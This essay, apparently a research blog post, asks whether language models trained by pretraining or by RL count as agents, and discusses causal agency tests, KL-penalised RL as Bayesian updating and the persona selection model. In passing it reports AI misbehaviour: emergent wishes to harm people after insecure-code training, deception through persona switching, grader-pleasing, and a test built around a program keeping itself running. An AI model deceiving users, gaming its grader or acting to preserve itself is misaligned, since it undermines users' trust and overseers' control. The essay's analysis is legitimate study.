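The paper's main example is a mouse on ice. It can go left or right, and it ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left and lets the mouse find out, the mouse starts going left. The experimenter can also test what the mouse is after by making its position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. The mouse then stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

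A thermostat fails this test. If an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. If the designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat reinforcement learning (RL) the same way. If the "continue" button on a railway site cancelled the booking, RL on that site would produce a policy that avoids the button, so the training process counts as an agent. A policy whose weights were already fixed when the button changed would generally keep clicking it, so the policy alone doesn't count.

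Pretraining, by contrast, adapts a model only to how its predictions are scored. If the button had always cancelled bookings but the training text were somehow the same, pretraining would produce exactly the same model, because the model's outputs have no effect on the text. In reality the text would have been different, since people would have learned to avoid the button and written about it. A base model's behaviour therefore does depend on consequences, but the people who wrote the text did the adapting, much as the thermostat's designers did for the thermostat.

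The verdict on fixed policies is also harder to apply to language models. Kenton and colleagues say their method reliably classifies humans as agents because people usually change their behaviour when they learn, for instance by being told, that its consequences have changed. A competent language model does this too. If the prompt says that "continue" now cancels the booking, the model will look for another button, with no change to its weights. The agents that worked out the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games did so without being told them. On this reading, a good enough model in a scaffold is an agent whether or not it was trained by reward.

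One could object that the model's policy hasn't changed, because it was always a rule for turning prompts into actions and only the prompt is new. The definition doesn't settle this. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the related criticism that the same causal model can be written with or without separate variables for the rules behind behaviour, and the method finds an agent in only one of these versions. It adds that the method is theoretical and can't be applied in practice.

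### How much of the network RL changes

A third approach is to ask where the system's abilities came from. If pretraining supplied nearly all of them, it seems odd to say that RL made the agent. Comparisons of success rates with one attempt and with many attempts have produced mixed evidence, and some researchers have examined the model's weights instead.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, including 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In two cases, the researchers repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were almost identical to those from the first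 training and did slightly better on tests.

Training by reward changed 14% of R1-Zero's weights. That figure doesn't measure how much of the model's ability came from the training, because a small change to the weights can change a model's behavior a lot. The changes were also spread over nearly every part of the network and had almost full rank, meaning that they weren't confined to a few directions in which the network could vary.

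Training by reward isn't the only kind of training that changes few weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the small number of changes came mainly from training on text close to what the model already writes. When a model imitated its own correct answers, with no RL, about 91% of its weights stayed the same. When models learned from pairs of better and worse answers that were unlike their own, less than 8% stayed the same. The finding shows that RL makes smaller adjustments than ordinary fine-tuning, but not which stage produced the ability to act.

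### RL as an update of the base model

There is a more exact way to describe what RL does to a language model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, consider RL with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Here $\pi_0(x)$ is the base model's probability of output $x$, $\pi(x)$ is the probability after training, $r(x)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

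Since $r(x)=\beta\log e^{r(x)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}$$

The expression under the fraction line is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, gives a distribution that does:

$$\pi^{*}(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

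Training can't change $Z$, so it does best when the divergence is zero, which happens when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$. The ideal result of training is therefore the base model with each output's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose the base model would choose the cheaper foreign booking site 1% of the time, and only that choice earns a reward of 1. With $\beta=0.2$, the reward multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148. Odds of 1 to 99 become 148 to 99, which is a probability of about 60%. The result depends heavily on the penalty:

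| Strength of the penalty ($\beta$) | Probability of the rewarded choice after training |
|---|---|
| No RL | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

If the base model gave the foreign site a probability of exactly zero, that probability would stay at zero under any penalty, because zero multiplied by 148 or any other number is still zero.

Filtering the base model's choices produces the same behaviour without further training. The base model proposes choices, and the filter always accepts the foreign site and accepts anything else with a probability of $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. On average it accepts about one proposal in 60, and 60% of the choices it accepts are the foreign site. Korbak and colleagues point out that filtering and RL are two ways to approximate the same distribution. This is a difficulty for the view that RL makes the difference between an agent and a language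 model, because the two systems behave identically and only one has been through RL.

However, the result doesn't show that the trained model is still only a predictor. The formula describes the base model when $\beta$ is very large, but as $\beta$ approaches zero it describes a system that always takes the best-rewarded action the base model could have taken. Since $\beta$ can vary continuously between these extremes, the difference between them in this formula is a matter of degree.

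### When training departs from the formula

The formula describes the best possible outcome, which real training may not reach. For example, an action with a probability of one in a trillion will in practice never turn up during training, so its probability will stay the same.

Some developers also use no penalty. Without a penalty or another constraint, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the best-rewarded outputs, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. In practice the difference may be small, since according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early.

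Other developers keep the penalty but move its reference point, as in ProRL. Two full rounds with $\beta=0.2$, the second starting from the result of the first, each multiply the odds by $e^5$. Together they have the same effect as one round with $\beta=0.1$ and raise the foreign site's probability to 99.6%. With enough rounds, the penalty hardly restrains the policy.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equation for whole runs of an agent. But a run on a real website includes events the policy doesn't control, such as another customer giving up a seat at the right moment. Multiplying the probability of every successful run would make those lucky events more likely too, which training can't do.

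### The network or the character

Korbak and colleagues describe how likely each output becomes, but not what inside the network produces it. To explain this, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a network to portray many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, people who use Claude or ChatGPT are mostly dealing with that character.

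This explains why models trained to slip security holes into code began to express a wish to harm people, although nothing in the training mentioned this. Marks and colleagues reason that someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious in other ways, so the training makes the Assistant more like that sort of person. The same training did not have this effect when the user asked for insecure code. Researchers have found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to being the Assistant. This direction also exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful professionals.

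Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all of an assistant's agency belongs to the character the model portrays, and they describe a range of views. On the "operating system" view, the network is only a simulator, and any goals are the Assistant's. On the "shoggoth" view, the network has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. On the intermediate "router" view, training creates a simple mechanism for choosing characters, and this mechanism can serve a goal that no character has. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the system would deceive its users without any character lying.

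Networks such as AlphaZero started from random weights and had no characters to portray, so RL can evidently create agency without them. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse existing characters where possible, as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. They also expect much larger amounts of later training to allow more agency outside any character, though they hadn't noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025.

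Their own tests count against the strictest version, in which a trained model remains a pure predictor. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads would mean giving Claude a task it likes, and tails one it dislikes. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the base model usually treated both as about equally likely. The model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had affected more than the Assistant's own responses.

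G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, also reports that trained models, unlike base models, can tell when they are producing their own text. In tests on Llama 3.1 70B, the Assistant usually recognised its own one-sentence summaries and almost never claimed those the same model had written as a pirate. When the model played a pirate or a dragon, its judgements about authorship depended on how surprising the text would have been to the Assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) similarly finds that characters played by a trained model keep some of the Assistant's internal features. Later training therefore seems to make the Assistant more permanent than one role among many, although it may have begun as one.

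### Objections to the persona account

One reader of the forum version, *The persona selection model*, objected that the account could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, the reader argued, so if models trained on it had stayed harmless, that would have counted as evidence too. A co-author replied that the training examples looked far worse than ordinary carelessness, and pointed to another experiment, in which models trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer as if it were the 19th century. The critic admitted that this was harder to explain away. I give the account some credit for such cases, but I agree with the critic that successful advance predictions would be more convincing.

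A reader who had brought up *AI 2027*, a scenario about the future of AI, raised another objection, which matters more for agents. The reader argued that heavy RL breaks down the distinction between the Assistant and the network, because the network stops being just a text predictor. The goals would then belong to something that grew out of the Assistant but no longer resembles any character in the training text. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* also questions whether RL selects among characters as imitation does. Imitation gives the model examples of how a particular kind of assistant behaves, whereas a reward for a finished booking gives it little information about character. The later copies of o3, which followed their grader's preferences more closely, fit this worry, though a character who wants to please the grader would behave the same way.

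### The objection that base models are already agents

Some forum writers argue that a base model is already an agent. They say that nearly all of its training text came from people pursuing goals, so pretraining is imitation learning on a very large collection of human behaviour. They add that base models write plans without being asked, and that people connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of its release in June 2020.

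An older theoretical result gives this some support. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) considers a designer who knows a suitable way to act in each possible environment but doesn't know which environment the agent will face. The best single agent, by the paper's measure, predicts what an agent suited to its environment would do next and acts on that prediction, learning from its observations. But it must treat its own past actions as interventions, whereas an ordinary predictor takes them as evidence, as the slot machine example showed.

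A base model is trained on text by people who wanted different things, and this is a better reason to think it has no goal of its own than the usual one, that it only responds to prompts. A chess program also does nothing until someone starts a game, yet it pursues a goal once it plays. A network that imitates both travellers and thieves has learned how to pursue many goals without having any one of them, so a prompt has to supply the goal. Some of the training text also comes from sources such as automatic weather stations, which have no goals to imitate.

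If one accepts the objection anyway, the original dispute disappears. Every language model would have been trained as an agent from the start, and nahoj's AI without goals could never have existed.

### Whether there is a stable agent at all

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue nearly the opposite, that even a language model in a scaffold isn't an agent in the normal sense. They think an observer must be able to tell an agent apart from its surroundings, and that it must remain the same agent both during a session and from one session to the next, and not contradict itself.

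They trace the difficulty to four features of language models. A model keeps no memory between calls, can respond differently to the same prompt, can behave very differently after small changes in wording, and receives all its information about the world as text. Adding a record of earlier steps helps, but the agent's continuity then depends on that record. If someone shortens or edits the record of a half-finished booking, the agent may drop a commitment to stay under 100 euros, because the network itself doesn't store it.

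This is a fair description of the agents of early 2025, and better scaffolds have reduced the problem without removing it. But some of these features aren't unique to language models. AlphaZero's network also keeps no memory from one game to the next, and many policies trained from scratch choose partly at random. If lack of memory disqualified a system, several standard examples of trained agents wouldn't count as agents either. Sensitivity to wording is more distinctive of language models, and RL can reduce it only in situations like those in its training.

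The argument does expose a gap in the answerer's test. A program passes if it succeeds at plans to keep itself running, but the test doesn't define "itself". *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses whether the model, one running instance or a persona should count as the mind, and the test requires the same choice. If an agent copies its notes to another computer and continues with a different language model, the persona may have survived without the original network.

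### Five cases

The tests give different verdicts on the same systems:

| System | Did its developers train it to act? | Does its behaviour depend on consequences? | Where did its ability come from? | Who acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No, unless pretraining was a step towards an agent | Only through the people who wrote the text | Pretraining | Nobody, or whichever character the text calls for |
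| Base model in a scaffold | No, but someone built the scaffold for this | Yes, if it adapts when told of a change | Pretraining, with help from the scaffold | The character in the prompt |
| Language model trained to imitate agents' records | Yes | Through the recorded agents, and as in the row above | Pretraining and the recorded agents | Probably a character like those agents |
| Language model trained by RL to act | Yes | Yes, through the training process, and often afterwards | Pretraining and RL, in disputed shares | The Assistant, the network or something in between |
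| Network trained by RL from scratch | Yes | Yes, through the training process, but generally not afterwards | RL | The network |

Only the network trained from scratch gets its ability to act entirely from RL, and it is the only one that clearly involves no character. Yet once its weights are fixed, it may adapt less well to a change than a base model that can read about the change. The purpose test, which separates systems that developers trained to act from systems they didn't, comes closest to the answerer's distinction.

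### What the word does to the forecast

The answerer expected the first program that passes the test to be one that somebody designed as an agent. How bold that forecast is depends on how much "designed" covers:

| Meaning of "designed as an agent" | What would prove the forecast wrong |
|---|---|
| Trained to act from random weights | Any agent built on a language model passes first |
| Trained to act at some stage | A language model that nobody trained to act passes first, with a prompt or a scaffold |
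| Intended by anyone to act, including a user who writes a prompt | An agent that nobody intended passes first |

The narrowest meaning brings the forecast close to Sutton's position, which the answerer explicitly didn't hold. Under the broadest, the forecast would exclude only accidents, such as the script in Veedrac's story that turns into an agent because someone asked for paperclips. Even nahoj's scenario would count as a success for the answerer, because the random user intends the chatbot to act as an agent.

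The answerer's wording best fits the middle meaning. It covers training a language model by RL or training a larger network that contains one, which would include a robot controller like π*0.6. It excludes a "pure simulacrum". The answerer didn't say whether imitating agents' records would be enough without RL. On this meaning, the forecast rules out the scenario nahoj had asked about.

But it rules out less in 2026 than it did in 2022, because leading laboratories now routinely train their models to act before releasing them. A random user who tells one of these models to behave as a goal-oriented AI is prompting a system that its developers already designed as an agent, in the answerer's sense. If that system passed the test, the forecast would be correct, even though the result would look to the user exactly like what nahoj described.
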